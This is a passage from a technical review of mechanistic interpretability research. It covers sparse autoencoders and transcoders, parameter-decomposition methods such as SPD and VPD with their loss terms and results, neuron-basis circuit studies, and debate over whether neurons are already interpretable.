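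Freezing attention leaves out another part of the computation. For example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows information flowing from the first "Sally" to the answer, but it doesn't show the interesting part, which is why an attention head attended to that word.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, partly filled this gap. An attention score is a dot product of a query and a key, so writing both positions as sums of features splits the score into pairs:

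score = Σᵢⱼ aᵢ aⱼ (vᵢᵀ W_QK vⱼ) + bias and error terms

Here, aᵢ and vᵢ are the activations and directions of features at the query position, aⱼ and vⱼ are those at the key position, and W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices. In the example, the relevant heads matched features for the name of an aunt or uncle at both positions. When the researchers removed this feature from the keys of selected heads, the model predicted generic aunts' names instead of "Sally".

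To get this effect, they had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of heads, but fewer than half as many when they froze the other heads. They suspect that the other heads were compensating, as in the hydra effect. The method explains attention scores but not the competition between positions that softmax creates. It also uses SAEs on the residual stream instead of transcoders, so influences through the MLPs are no longer linear.

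### One concept in many features

Functional modularity also requires a model to use the same parts for the same job wherever it occurs. Features often fail this test. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. Features also became less general as the CLT grew. This is feature splitting, in which one concept becomes many narrower features. In a related problem, absorption, a general feature does not activate on some cases because more specific features cover them. For example, a feature for American cities might not activate on New York or Los Angeles.

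Splitting makes it hard to tell whether a model reuses a circuit. If two prompts activate different "during" features, the overlap between those parts of their graphs is zero, even if the model does the same thing both times. Grouping the features into one supernode raises the overlap to 1, but that measurement then depends on a researcher's judgement about which features belong together. A smaller CLT would split concepts less, but it would also capture less of the model's computation.

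### Autoencoders on random transformers

Readable features might also come from the text instead of from anything the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this by training SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. Some copies had new weights drawn with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and others had the weights from before training.

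They measured readability automatically, using one language model call to describe a feature from texts that activate it and another to judge from the description whether highlighted words activate the feature. In many settings, the random transformers scored about as well as the trained ones, especially among the larger models. Scores fell to near chance in a control where every occurrence of a word got a new random vector.

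A likely reason is that text is sparse, since most words are absent from any passage. A random network can preserve that sparsity, so an SAE can find a feature for a particular word. The random transformers' features did tend to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, whereas the trained models' features became less tied to single tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues conclude that high average scores do not show that an SAE has found learned computations. They explicitly stop short of concluding that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

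*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reverses the control by keeping the trained model and freezing parts of the SAE at random values. In four comparisons, the best frozen version explained 7 to 8 percentage points less of the variation in activations than a fully trained SAE. The paper also tested causal editing, which means changing the model through the SAE's features. There, the frozen version scored 1.0 and 2.3 points higher than the trained SAE in two comparisons and at most 0.5 points lower in the other two. These results weaken the case for trusting a feature because it has a good label. They do not undermine the evidence from the Texas and California swap, which changed the model's answer as predicted from the graph.

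### Making the connections sparse

Farnik and colleagues, who include three of the researchers behind the random-transformer test, offer a partial reply. They train two SAEs together, one on an MLP's input and one on its output, and penalise the connections between them. The connections form a Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each output feature changes when an input feature changes slightly. If raising a Dallas feature by 0.1 raises a Texas feature by 0.05, that entry is 0.5. The loss is

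MSE(x, x̂) + MSE(y, ŷ) + (λ/k²) Σᵢⱼ |Jᵢⱼ|

where MSE is the mean squared error, x and y are the MLP's input and output, and k is the number of active features on each side. With 32,000 features on each side and 1,000 tokens in a batch, the full matrices would have about a trillion entries. But only the active features matter, so with k = 32 there are just 1,024 entries per token. Training such a pair takes about twice as long as training one ordinary SAE.

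In Pythia-410M, a λ of about 0.5 removed most of the large Jacobian entries while raising the language model's loss only slightly more than ordinary SAEs do. A Jacobian measures only the effect of small changes, so Farnik and colleagues also tested a larger one, lowering input features by 1 when a typical activation was 2.5. The Jacobian predicted the size of the resulting change almost exactly for 97.7% of feature pairs. *SCALAR* (2025), a benchmark for connections between features, warns that inactive features can make the connections look sparser than they are. Farnik and colleagues avoid this by counting only pairs of active features.

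The same SAE training produced much sparser connections in the trained transformer than in a randomly initialised one. With ordinary SAEs, the trained model's connections were only slightly sparser. So the penalty is needed to bring out most of the sparsity, but it produces less from random weights, which suggests that training the transformer gives its MLP some sparse structure.

The evidence covers one MLP layer at a time, and a chain of sparse layers could still connect almost everything to everything else. *Sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* extends the idea to whole models by training each feature to depend on only a few earlier ones, and reports "moderately encouraging" preliminary results.

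## Splitting the weights into separately removable parts

Transcoders re-express a model's computation through a second network, so a feature circuit's tidiness may come from that network. Parameter decomposition instead splits the model's own weights into pieces that add up to the original weights. Switching off some pieces gives a different set of weights for the same architecture.

That the parts add up to the original weights is a weak requirement, because a weight of 5 can be split into 2 + 3 but also into 100 − 95. The rest of the method consists of rules for choosing among the possible splits, and whether the model uses the resulting parts depends on those rules.

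### From full-size pieces to rank-one pieces

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced the approach in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, with a method called attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). They treat all the weights of a network as one long vector and look for vectors that sum to it. They argue that if a network stores a fact only once, such as the fact that the sky is blue, a single direction in weight space should hold it, even if the fact involves neurons in several layers. Removing the weights along that direction should change the output only on texts that use the fact.

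APD trains the pieces to meet three conditions. They must sum to the original weights, as few as possible should account for the output on any one input, and each should be simple, meaning that it involves few layers and low-rank matrices. To meet the second condition, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each piece matters to the output, then trains the k pieces with the highest estimates to reproduce the output by themselves. Braun and colleagues used APD to recover the known mechanisms of three toy networks.

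*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) explains why APD is impractical for larger networks. Its gradient estimates can be badly wrong, as they can in attribution patching. It works only for a narrow range of settings, including k, which researchers must choose in advance. It also needs a lot of memory, because each piece is as large as the whole network. Splitting a network with 28 million weights into ten thousand pieces would mean storing 280 billion numbers.

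Their own method, SPD, splits each weight matrix separately into rank-one matrices, called parameter subcomponents:

W ≈ Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ

A rank-one matrix outputs U_c multiplied by the dot product of its input with V_c, so V_c is the direction it reads and U_c is the direction it writes. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the subcomponents can separate concepts stored in superposition.

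Subcomponents can also separate jobs that share neurons, as in the earlier example of two neurons with activations a + b and a − b. A matrix that passes both activations on unchanged is the sum of two subcomponents. One reads along (0.5, 0.5), which gives a, and writes along (1, 1). The other reads along (0.5, −0.5), which gives b, and writes along (1, −1). When b is zero, removing the second subcomponent changes nothing, even though both neurons are active.

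### Deciding which subcomponents an input needs

SPD replaced APD's gradient estimates with a criterion based on removal. A subcomponent is causally important on an input to the extent that fully or partly removing it would change the output. Testing every removal would take far too many runs, so another network, the causal importance function, learns to predict each subcomponent's importance as a value g between 0 and 1. In SPD, this function consists of one tiny network per subcomponent, whose only input is the number that the subcomponent has read.

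SPD worked on toy networks, including some that were too difficult for APD. In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues used adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) to extend it to a whole language model. VPD's causal importance function is a single transformer that receives the activations from every layer and token position. Based on its dimensions, it has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the language model they decomposed.

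The predicted values limit a mask m, a number that multiplies each subcomponent:

m = g + (1 − g)r, with r between 0 and 1

If g is 1, the mask is always 1 and the subcomponent stays fully on. If g is 0, the mask equals r, which can be anything from 0 (fully off) to 1 (fully on). If g is 0.3, the mask lies between 0.3 and 1. The masked subcomponents form a new matrix, W′ = Σ_c m_c U_c V_cᵀ, with different masks at each token position. Training then compares the outputs of the masked and original models.

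An importance function this large could in principle perform some of the language model's computation, because choosing which subcomponents to keep can steer the output. VPD makes this harder by varying r, which usually leaves the unselected subcomponents partly on.

### The five loss terms

VPD trains the subcomponents and the importance function together on a weighted sum of five terms. Two of them have the same form:

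L_recon = (1/B) Σ_b D(f(x_b | W), f(x_b | W′))

Here B is the number of texts in a batch, and D is the KL divergence between the original and masked models' predictions. The stochastic reconstruction loss uses random values of r, while the adversarial reconstruction loss uses gradient ascent to find values that maximise D. SPD used only random values, which seldom produce the most harmful combinations. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without the adversarial loss, gradient ascent could find masks that made the output worse than random.

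The importance minimality loss pushes the values of g towards zero:

L_imp = (1/BT) Σ |g|^p

The sum covers every subcomponent at each of T positions in every text. Without this term, the importance function could set every g to 1, and the method would never remove anything. During training, p falls from 2.0 to 0.4. A g of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the sum when p is 2.0 but 0.40 when p is 0.4. By the end of training, a small g therefore does little to lower the sum unless it is almost exactly zero.

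The frequency minimality loss penalises subcomponents that many positions need:

L_freq = (1/BT) Σ |g|^p log₂(1 + s_c)

where s_c is the total of |g|^p for subcomponent c over the whole batch. This term is necessary because a single rank-one matrix can hold two unrelated circuits. Suppose one subcomponent matters at eight positions, four for each circuit. Splitting it in two leaves the sum in the importance minimality loss at 8. But the sum in the frequency term falls from 8 log₂ 9, or 25.4, to 2 × 4 log₂ 5, or 18.6. Bushnaq and colleagues added the term after seeing subcomponents that seemed to do one job when the number they read was positive and another when it was negative.

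The last term is the mean squared difference between the original matrices and the sums of their subcomponents. VPD also treats the difference, Δ, as an extra piece whose importance is always zero. All the pieces therefore sum exactly to the original weights, but the output must still be preserved when Δ is removed. In the main experiment, the coefficients were 0.5 for each reconstruction loss, 0.0002 for importance, 0.0001 for frequency and 10 million for the squared difference.

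The test would be too strict if the optimiser could choose the values of r separately for each text. Suppose a model has 100 inactive circuits in superposition, of which 50 add 0.01 to some value and 50 subtract 0.01. These effects cancel, but the optimiser could remove just the 50 circuits that subtract, leaving an error of 0.5. Bushnaq and colleagues do not want to count such circuits as used, so when they evaluate a decomposition, they make the optimiser apply the same values of r to every text in a batch. Interference varies between texts, so this restriction directs the optimiser towards faults that recur across the batch.

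### Why parts must be removable in any combination

A decomposition could pass a weaker test without describing the model at all. For example, Bushnaq and colleagues imagine a lookup table that has a separate piece for each training input, which reproduces the model's output on that input. One leftover piece, which is never important, makes the pieces add up to the model's weights.

For example, suppose a network has a single weight of 2, which doubles its input, and the training inputs are 1 and 3. The table has a piece with a weight of 2 for each input and a leftover piece of −2, so the total is 2. On the input 1, the first piece alone gives the right answer, 2, so the other two can be removed together. But removing only the leftover gives 4, and removing only the second piece gives 0. The table therefore fails if the unused pieces must be removable in any combination, while a single piece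 with a weight of 2 passes.

This stricter requirement also lets explanations of single inputs combine into wider ones. Let S₁ be the set of pieces that are important on input x₁, and S₂ the set for x₂. The requirement says that for every set T that contains S₁,

f(x₁ | Σ_(i∈T) θᵢ) ≈ f(x₁ | θ)

where θᵢ is piece i and θ is the full set of weights. The union of S₁ and S₂ contains S₁, so a model made from the union gives nearly the right output on x₁. The union also contains S₂, so the same is true for x₂. In the lookup table, by contrast, the union for the inputs 1 and 3 has a weight of 4 and gets both wrong.

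The argument works for any number of inputs. The union of the sets for all texts with an open bracket contains the set for each one, so a model made from that union should close every bracket. If every permitted combination keeps the KL divergence below some limit, the union does too, so the error doesn't build up as more inputs are added.

The adversarial results are a better guide than the random-mask results to whether explanations will combine. A union switches some related subcomponents fully on and everything else fully off. Random masks almost never produce such a combination, so passing a test with them doesn't establish that explanations will combine.

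### A language model in 10,000 pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, trained on part of the Pile, a large collection of text. They excluded the matrices that convert between tokens and vectors, leaving 24 matrices with about 28 million weights. They provided 38,912 subcomponents, of which training used 9,972. On average, 205 subcomponents mattered at any one token position, or eight or nine per matrix, although the matrices have up to 768 independent directions.

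The table shows how well the model predicts text under different masks, always without Δ. "Compute recovered" is the share of its training that the original model needed to reach the same loss as the masked model.

| Mask | Loss | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents on | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random, between g and 1 | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| On only if g is above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
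| On only if g is above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Equal to g | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| On only if g is above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Removing the subcomponents with a g of zero raises the loss by 0.22 nats, from 2.72 to 2.94, so they do have some effect. The model that remains is about as good as the original was after 12% of its training. Training directly for a low loss under this mask would have been easy, but the result could have been as uninformative as the lookup table.

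The adversarial results are worse. In these tests, the optimiser could change only the subcomponents that the importance function marked as unimportant, and it had to make the same changes for all 128 texts in a batch.

| Optimiser steps | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, a model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. Removing some combinations of supposedly unused subcomponents therefore makes the model far worse than this uniform model.

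Bushnaq and colleagues expect that much more robustness is possible, but they don't want complete robustness, because that would count harmless interference as part of the computation. They suggest that a decomposition needs to withstand only the removals that researchers would realistically make, and they say it is unclear whether this one is robust enough for local explanations to combine. The derivation is sound for an ideal decomposition, but this one meets the derivation's main condition only roughly.

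### The comparison with transcoders

To compare VPD with transcoders, Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers at once and measured the rise in loss. VPD raised the loss less than both per-layer and cross-layer transcoders for a given number of active units, and also for a given number of active parameters. But VPD was trained on the model's final output, while the transcoders were trained to reproduce each layer's output.

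When the researchers trained the transcoders on the final output as well, VPD's advantage disappeared. Per-layer transcoders with 16 active features, trained and tested with the original model's activations as inputs, raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD. Their increase rose to between 2.9 and 3.5 when each transcoder instead received activations that contained the errors of earlier ones. Transcoders trained with those errors raised the loss by 1.6 to 2.2 when tested on the original activations. VPD's increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 throughout.

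A transcoder that exactly reproduced its MLP would do equally well in both tests. The large differences suggest that the transcoders had learned to correct for each other's errors, which makes them poor descriptions of the individual layers. VPD's stability is better evidence that it captures the original computation than its initial lead in sparsity was.

VPD also seems to split concepts less than transcoders do. The researchers varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the number in the main experiment. By a stricter count than the one above, VPD used 6,500 to 7,000 each time, while the number of transcoder features grew almost in proportion to the space available. VPD splits concepts less because subcomponents marked as unimportant must be removable in any combination. If many narrow subcomponents shared one job and only one were marked as important at a time,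 masks that partly switched on the others would make the output too large.

VPD's subcomponents were about as readable as ordinary transcoder features, but only after the researchers ignored importance values below 0.1. They measured readability by having a language model pick, from five texts, the one that did not activate a given unit.

### Whether two runs find the same parts

If the subcomponents are the model's real parts, running VPD from a different random start should find the same ones. Bushnaq and colleagues matched each subcomponent with the most similar one from another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.28, compared with 0.01 for untrained subcomponents. The reading directions alone had a similarity of 0.52 and the writing directions 0.48. Ordinary per-layer transcoders were much more consistent, at 0.81, though transcoders trained on the final output scored 0.44.

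Some of this variation between runs may be harmless. If a job requires a rank-two matrix, only the sum of its two subcomponents matters, and each run can divide that sum differently. Bushnaq and colleagues also suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions. But a researcher who explains a single subcomponent can't assume that it is one of the model's natural units.

Grouping subcomponents that belong to the same job should remove the harmless variation. The clustering method in VPD looks for groups that minimise

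Σᵢ sᵢ(log₂ k + α rᵢ)

where k is the number of groups, sᵢ is how often group i is important and rᵢ is how many subcomponents it contains. The first part is the cost of naming the groups in use, and the second is the cost of describing them. Merging two subcomponents pays off if inputs nearly always need both.

The researchers seldom used these groups and did not carefully tune α, which sets the balance between the two costs. The groups' similarity between runs was only 0.32, barely higher than that of single subcomponents. The clustering also groups only subcomponents that are important at the same token position, so it would miss a circuit whose query and key parts work at different positions. VPD has therefore produced small removable parts, but not yet a tested set of modules made from them.

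### Attention behaviours spread over several heads

A subcomponent of a query or key matrix can extend across all the heads in its layer. If x is the residual stream at the query position and y is the stream at the key position, the attention score in head h is

scoreʰ = Σ_(c,c′) (V_c · x)(U_cʰ · R U_c′ʰ)(V_c′ · y)

Here c runs over query subcomponents and c′ over key subcomponents. U_cʰ is the part of U_c that lies in head h, and R is a rotation that depends on the distance between the two positions. Both V terms are the same for every head, and only the middle term differs. A single pair of subcomponents can therefore produce related behaviour in several heads.

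In the model's second layer, one such pair directs attention to recent tokens. Both subcomponents are important on over 96% of tokens and have substantial weights in several heads. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other query subcomponent in the layer did not noticeably change average attention.

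The same query subcomponent also interacts with a key subcomponent for punctuation, brackets and line breaks, and this second pair directs attention to earlier boundaries in the text. A researcher studying whole heads would find both behaviours in mostly the same heads, but splitting the weights shows that they use different key subcomponents. The evidence for the second behaviour is weaker because it comes from the pair's contribution to the attention scores, not from an ablation.

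Another query subcomponent in the layer activates strongly on verbs such as "is" and "seems". It usually matters only when the verb follows a word such as "it" or "there", because it needs a matching key to affect attention. After "she", it is just as active but usually makes no difference, so a list of texts that activate it would misrepresent its function.

### A circuit for "her"

Bushnaq and colleagues traced how the model predicts "her" after "The princess lost". The full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They trained new importance values for this one prediction, again with random and adversarial masks, and found a circuit of 150 subcomponents. With only those subcomponents on, that probability rose to 1.000. Under adversarial masks it was 0.443, so even this circuit is somewhat incomplete.

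The two strongest influences on the answer come from separate paths. The first starts at "princess", passes through two subcomponents in the first layer's MLP, and carries gender information to the position of "lost" through the last layer's attention. Removing the attention output subcomponent on this path from the full model makes "his" the most likely continuation. The second path, through the third layer's MLP, detects the verb and makes a pronoun more likely. One of the first-layer subcomponents responds not only to female names but also to other text, some of it scientific.

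When the researchers left out the random and adversarial masks, they found a circuit of six subcomponents that matched these two paths almost exactly. The circuit gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model's. Under adversarial masks, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six subcomponents are enough to predict "her" when everything else is off, but they can't counteract the model's other computations that favour different words.

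A similar experiment tested a circuit for closing an angle bracket. Removing the circuit's attention output subcomponents in the second layer from the full model cut the probability of the correct bracket from 0.547 to 0.015. When only the circuit was on, with no adversarial masks, removing the same subcomponents left the probability at about 1.000. A researcher using only the second test would have wrongly concluded that the second layer's attention didn't matter.

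For "The prince lost", the circuit for "his" had 160 subcomponents, of which 95 also appeared at the same positions in the circuit for "her", an overlap of 0.44. The shared parts include those that detect the verb, while the path for female gender is missing. This is the pattern one would hope to see if the parts are reusable, but the researchers traced only the strongest paths and did not explain most of either circuit.

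### Changing the model by hand

If a subcomponent has one function, changing what it writes should change that function and little else. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on a subcomponent important on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)". They replaced its writing direction with one that promotes the letter "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. The edit worked and had limited side effects.

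They compared it with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small low-rank addition to a weight matrix. With ten training examples, LoRA caused less disturbance than the manual edit in the text around emoticons but more in other text. With 947 examples, LoRA did better on both. The researchers say they deliberately picked a favourable case, because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents used only for emoticons. The edit therefore supports their reading of this subcomponent, but it isn't evidence that most behaviours have their own part.

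### Recovering only the parts for one kind of text

Decomposing a whole model takes a lot of compute, and the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that demonstrations have reached only about 100 million parameters. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, July 2026) proposed decomposing only the weights that matter for a chosen set of texts. Everything else goes into Δ, which can now be large.

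The method trains on two streams of text. On the chosen texts, an optimiser picks harmful combinations of Δ and the unimportant subcomponents to remove, so the remaining subcomponents have to reproduce the output. On ordinary text, Δ stays fully on. Training penalises importance on both streams, which discourages subcomponents that interfere with unrelated text.

They applied this to the four-layer model, using CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages, as the chosen text. It took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition and produced 1,638 subcomponents. A model made only from these had a KL divergence from the original of about 0.6 on CSS and at least 2 on every other language they tried. This tests in practice whether the parts for many inputs combine into a working whole. It partly succeeded, since 0.6 is still a considerable error.

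Removing all 1,638 subcomponents would affect more than CSS, because many of them also matter for other text. Vigouroux and Sharkey found some that are specific to CSS, including one that is active on indentation in CSS but not in Python. Removing such a subcomponent made predictions worse on CSS and left them unchanged on other languages.

Their most precise edit was in a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters outside its embeddings. They decomposed it on only two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which programmers almost always complete with "np" and "pd". Removing the subcomponents specific to either prompt erased its completion, while the divergence on other text stayed below 0.01. They then swapped the writing directions within each of two pairs of subcomponents. As predicted, the edited model completed "numpy" with "pd" and "pandas" with "np", including in ordinary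 code. This is stronger evidence than reproducing the original output, because these were the only pairs they tried and they hadn't trained the method for such swaps, although two short memorised phrases are an easy test case.

The method can also miss spare copies of a mechanism. If the decomposition marks one copy as important and the other as unimportant, the output stays correct whatever happens to the second, so the decomposition passes even the strictest removal test. The importance penalty favours marking only one copy as important. A researcher who used the decomposition to erase a dangerous fact might remove that copy and leave the other working.

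Vigouroux and Sharkey looked for this by removing each subcomponent twice, once from the full model and once from a model containing only the important subcomponents. If removal does harm only in the second case, something outside the circuit is probably compensating in the full model. They first tried the test on a toy network trained to copy a number through either of two attention layers, and the decomposition had missed many of the copies. They also found signs of missed copies in the CSS decomposition but not in the one for "np" and "pd". The test detects only nearly complete compensation, so it applies to a small fraction of subcomponents. The full decompositions have the same problem, which is also unsolved.

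### Sparse connections without an importance function

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, published in August, divide weights by a different rule. They approximate a matrix W by the product of two matrices, A and B, in which many entries are zero:

minimise the average of ‖hW − hAB‖², with at most K nonzero entries in A and B together

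Here h is an activation vector from a small sample of text. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a rank-one unit. Unlike a VPD subcomponent, the unit reads from and writes to a limited number of coordinates. The method has no importance function, and its objective doesn't require that only a few units matter on each input.

For one MLP matrix in GPT-2 Small, this method needed only a few thousand tokens to produce a close approximation, while transcoders needed about a million. The researchers then looked for circuits on four tasks, including indirect object identification, by keeping the highest-ranked units and setting the others to their averages. Their circuits needed fewer connections than those from transcoders or a modified VPD to reach the same levels of sufficiency and necessity. They found the same for single matrices in larger models, up to Qwen3.5-27B.

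Counting connections favours Yan and colleagues' method by design. A dense rank-one piece of that 3,072-by-768 GPT-2 matrix has 3,840 connections, however simple its function. They also report needing fewer units, which the way of counting connections doesn't explain. However, they left the original VPD out of the circuit comparison because it approximated the single matrix too poorly, and instead used a version trained to reproduce the matrix's output.

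They also replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small. The accumulated errors gave a loss of 3.90, and retraining the nonzero entries lowered it to 3.44. That retraining makes the circuits harder to attribute to the original model, because it changed the weights to suit the sparse form.

Yan and colleagues test circuits by fixing all the unselected units at once, at their averages in the main comparisons and at zero in a repeat on the single GPT-2 matrix. They don't test other combinations. The circuit of six subcomponents for "her" passed a similar test but failed badly when the other subcomponents could vary. Yan and colleagues also measured how pairs of units combine in an MLP and found widespread interactions through the nonlinear function, so they caution against treating every unit as independent or as having a single meaning.

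## Using the model's own neurons as the parts

Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and parameter decomposition all construct new units before anyone traces a circuit. In 2026 several research groups argued that this step is often unnecessary because a model's own neurons are already readable enough. If they are right, one source of doubt about tidy circuits disappears, because without a second network there is no reconstruction error and the parts can't be products of that network's training. But researchers still have to choose an activation threshold, decide what counts as one job and select the texts to test. A readable neuron may also take part in many circuits.

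### What a gated neuron computes

The neurons described so far take one reading of the residual stream and pass it through a function such as ReLU. Most current models use gated neurons instead, commonly of a type called SwiGLU. A gated neuron takes two readings of the stream x, along directions g and u, and multiplies them:

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. The first reading therefore works as a gate. If it is strongly positive, the second reading passes through with its sign unchanged, and if it is strongly negative, the activation is close to zero.

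| First reading (gate) | Second reading | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.72 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.72 |
| −3 | 2 | −0.28 |
| −3 | −2 | 0.28 |

The neuron then adds a × w to the residual stream. The output vector w is a column of the MLP's second matrix, so it is the same on every text. The text affects only how much of w the neuron adds or subtracts.

Since adding a vector and subtracting it have opposite effects, a neuron's positive and negative activations often do different jobs. Researchers call each sign a pole and describe the two poles separately. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B whose activation is negative on plural subjects in English and positive, less cleanly, on plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. Each pole counts as having one job even though the neuron has two,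 so figures for poles look better than figures for whole neurons would.

### Circuits made of neurons

There is more reason to treat neurons as natural parts than most other coordinates in a model. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons' axes would change what the layer computes. This reason doesn't apply to the entries of an MLP layer's output. Arora and colleagues point out that earlier studies often used these outputs when they compared "neurons" with learned features. Using the activations inside the MLP instead made circuits about 100 times smaller.

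Their main test was subject–verb agreement, with sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", which should continue with "have" rather than "has". For each of four sentence types, they ranked neurons using 300 pairs of sentences that differed in whether the subject was singular or plural. They then left the highest-ranked neurons unchanged, fixed the others at their average values, and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained on 40 new pairs.

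Ranking neurons with integrated gradients still produced somewhat larger circuits than using SAE features. Relevance patching removed this difference. It replaces every nonlinear step with a linear one that gives the same result on the current input, and it needs one backward pass instead of the ten used for integrated gradients. A gated neuron multiplies two readings after applying the SiLU function to one of them. An ordinary gradient would assign the whole product to each reading, so relevance patching halves the credits. For readings of 3 and 2, the activation is 5.72, but without halving, the credits would add up to 11.43.

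With this ranking, about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the model's preference, and ablating them removed nearly all of it. The model has about 459,000 neurons at every token position. Circuits of SAE features had to be about the same size, so on this task the features had no sparsity advantage to offset their reconstruction error. As with other circuits tested by mean ablation, the count leaves out neurons that behave the same way on all the sentences.

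Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas experiment of Lindsey and colleagues, using the chat version of the Llama model and no transcoder. Tracing one prompt gave 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups: Dallas, Texas, "state", "capital", naming a capital and naming Austin. Picking neurons by their descriptions makes a sensible diagram likely, so interventions are better evidence. The researchers multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4, chosen separately for each group. This changed the model's top answer in the expected way for every group except "state". Suppressing the Texas neurons, for example, made the model name capitals of other states.

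In most of the 50 similar questions in the dataset, rescaling one particular neuron for naming a capital was enough on its own to make the model answer with the state instead of its capital. Finding the same steps in a different model, without a transcoder, is some evidence that the transcoder didn't create them. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had not known which groups to look for.

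### The argument that networks are "already clean"

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers had misread the evidence for tangled neurons. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, co-wrote *Zoom In*, which contains the best-known examples of that evidence.

Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% have two related functions, and the remaining 2% to 4% are still unexplained. Earlier figures were far lower. When Bricken and colleagues rated neurons in a small one-layer model for interpretability, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14. In a 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable by the most generous measure. Models, tools and standards have all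 changed since then, so we can't attribute the whole increase to cleaner neurons.

Cammarata also reinterprets the image classifier behind the original evidence. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks the neuron for cats and cars was responding to a V shape found in both. *Zoom In* had looked for something that cats and cars share and ruled it out. It isn't clear how a V shape would explain why cat legs also activated the neuron. *Zoom In* also showed a car detector feeding into a set of dog neurons, supposedly so that later neurons could recover the car from the combination. Cammarata now writes that nothing uses the combination, and knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

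A retraining experiment is better evidence for the argument than these second looks. Almost none of the last-layer neurons in the original InceptionV1 image classifier were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained it with newer architectural improvements, keeping the same size and training data, and found 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. The network also stayed easy to interpret across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smallest versions had neurons for broader categories, such as cars in general, where larger versions had neurons for particular cars. The superposition hypothesis suggests that networks put unrelated concepts together when they run short of neurons, whereas these small networks used broader concepts. These results show that an image classifier's neurons don't have to mix unrelated concepts, but they are only indirect evidence about language models.

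For the mixtures that remain, Cammarata proposes an explanation called recursive generalization, in which a neuron's new uses grow out of its existing ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself". Each step is sensible, but "do it yourself" doesn't contain "iy", so a researcher who saw only the trained model might conclude that the neuron combines two unrelated things.

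This explanation needs some care, because almost any two topics can be linked through a few intermediate ones. But we can test it by checking the order in which the neuron's responses develop during training. If recursive generalization is right, the neuron should respond to "diy" before it responds to "do it yourself", and Cammarata reports seeing responses grow this way wherever it was possible to look. If unrelated concepts share a neuron only because they seldom interfere, we wouldn't expect the linking step to come first.

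Other researchers were less impressed. The same news article reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considered the essay little more than a hunch, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's inner workings. Hilton's figure is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, because knowing what each neuron responds to is only a small part of knowing how neurons work together.

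### Weak activations, modes and descriptions

Cammarata's essay is explicitly informal. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, 2026) followed in November with measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This model is a mixture of experts. Each MLP layer consists of many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. An additional shared expert processes every token.

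Tigges and colleagues first asked how many activations the model needs. On every token, they kept the 320 strongest activations among the 4,096 neurons in a layer's chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. This raised the loss by 2.9%.

Setting one weak activation to zero changes little, but the effects of thousands could add up. Suppose 320 neurons have an activation of 1 and the other 3,776 have an activation of 0.05, and their output vectors all have length 1 and are nearly perpendicular. The squared length of the combined output is then roughly 320 from the strong neurons plus 9.4 from the weak ones. If the weak activations were 0.3 instead, they would contribute about 340, more than the strong ones. The small rise in loss suggests that the real model is closer to the first case.

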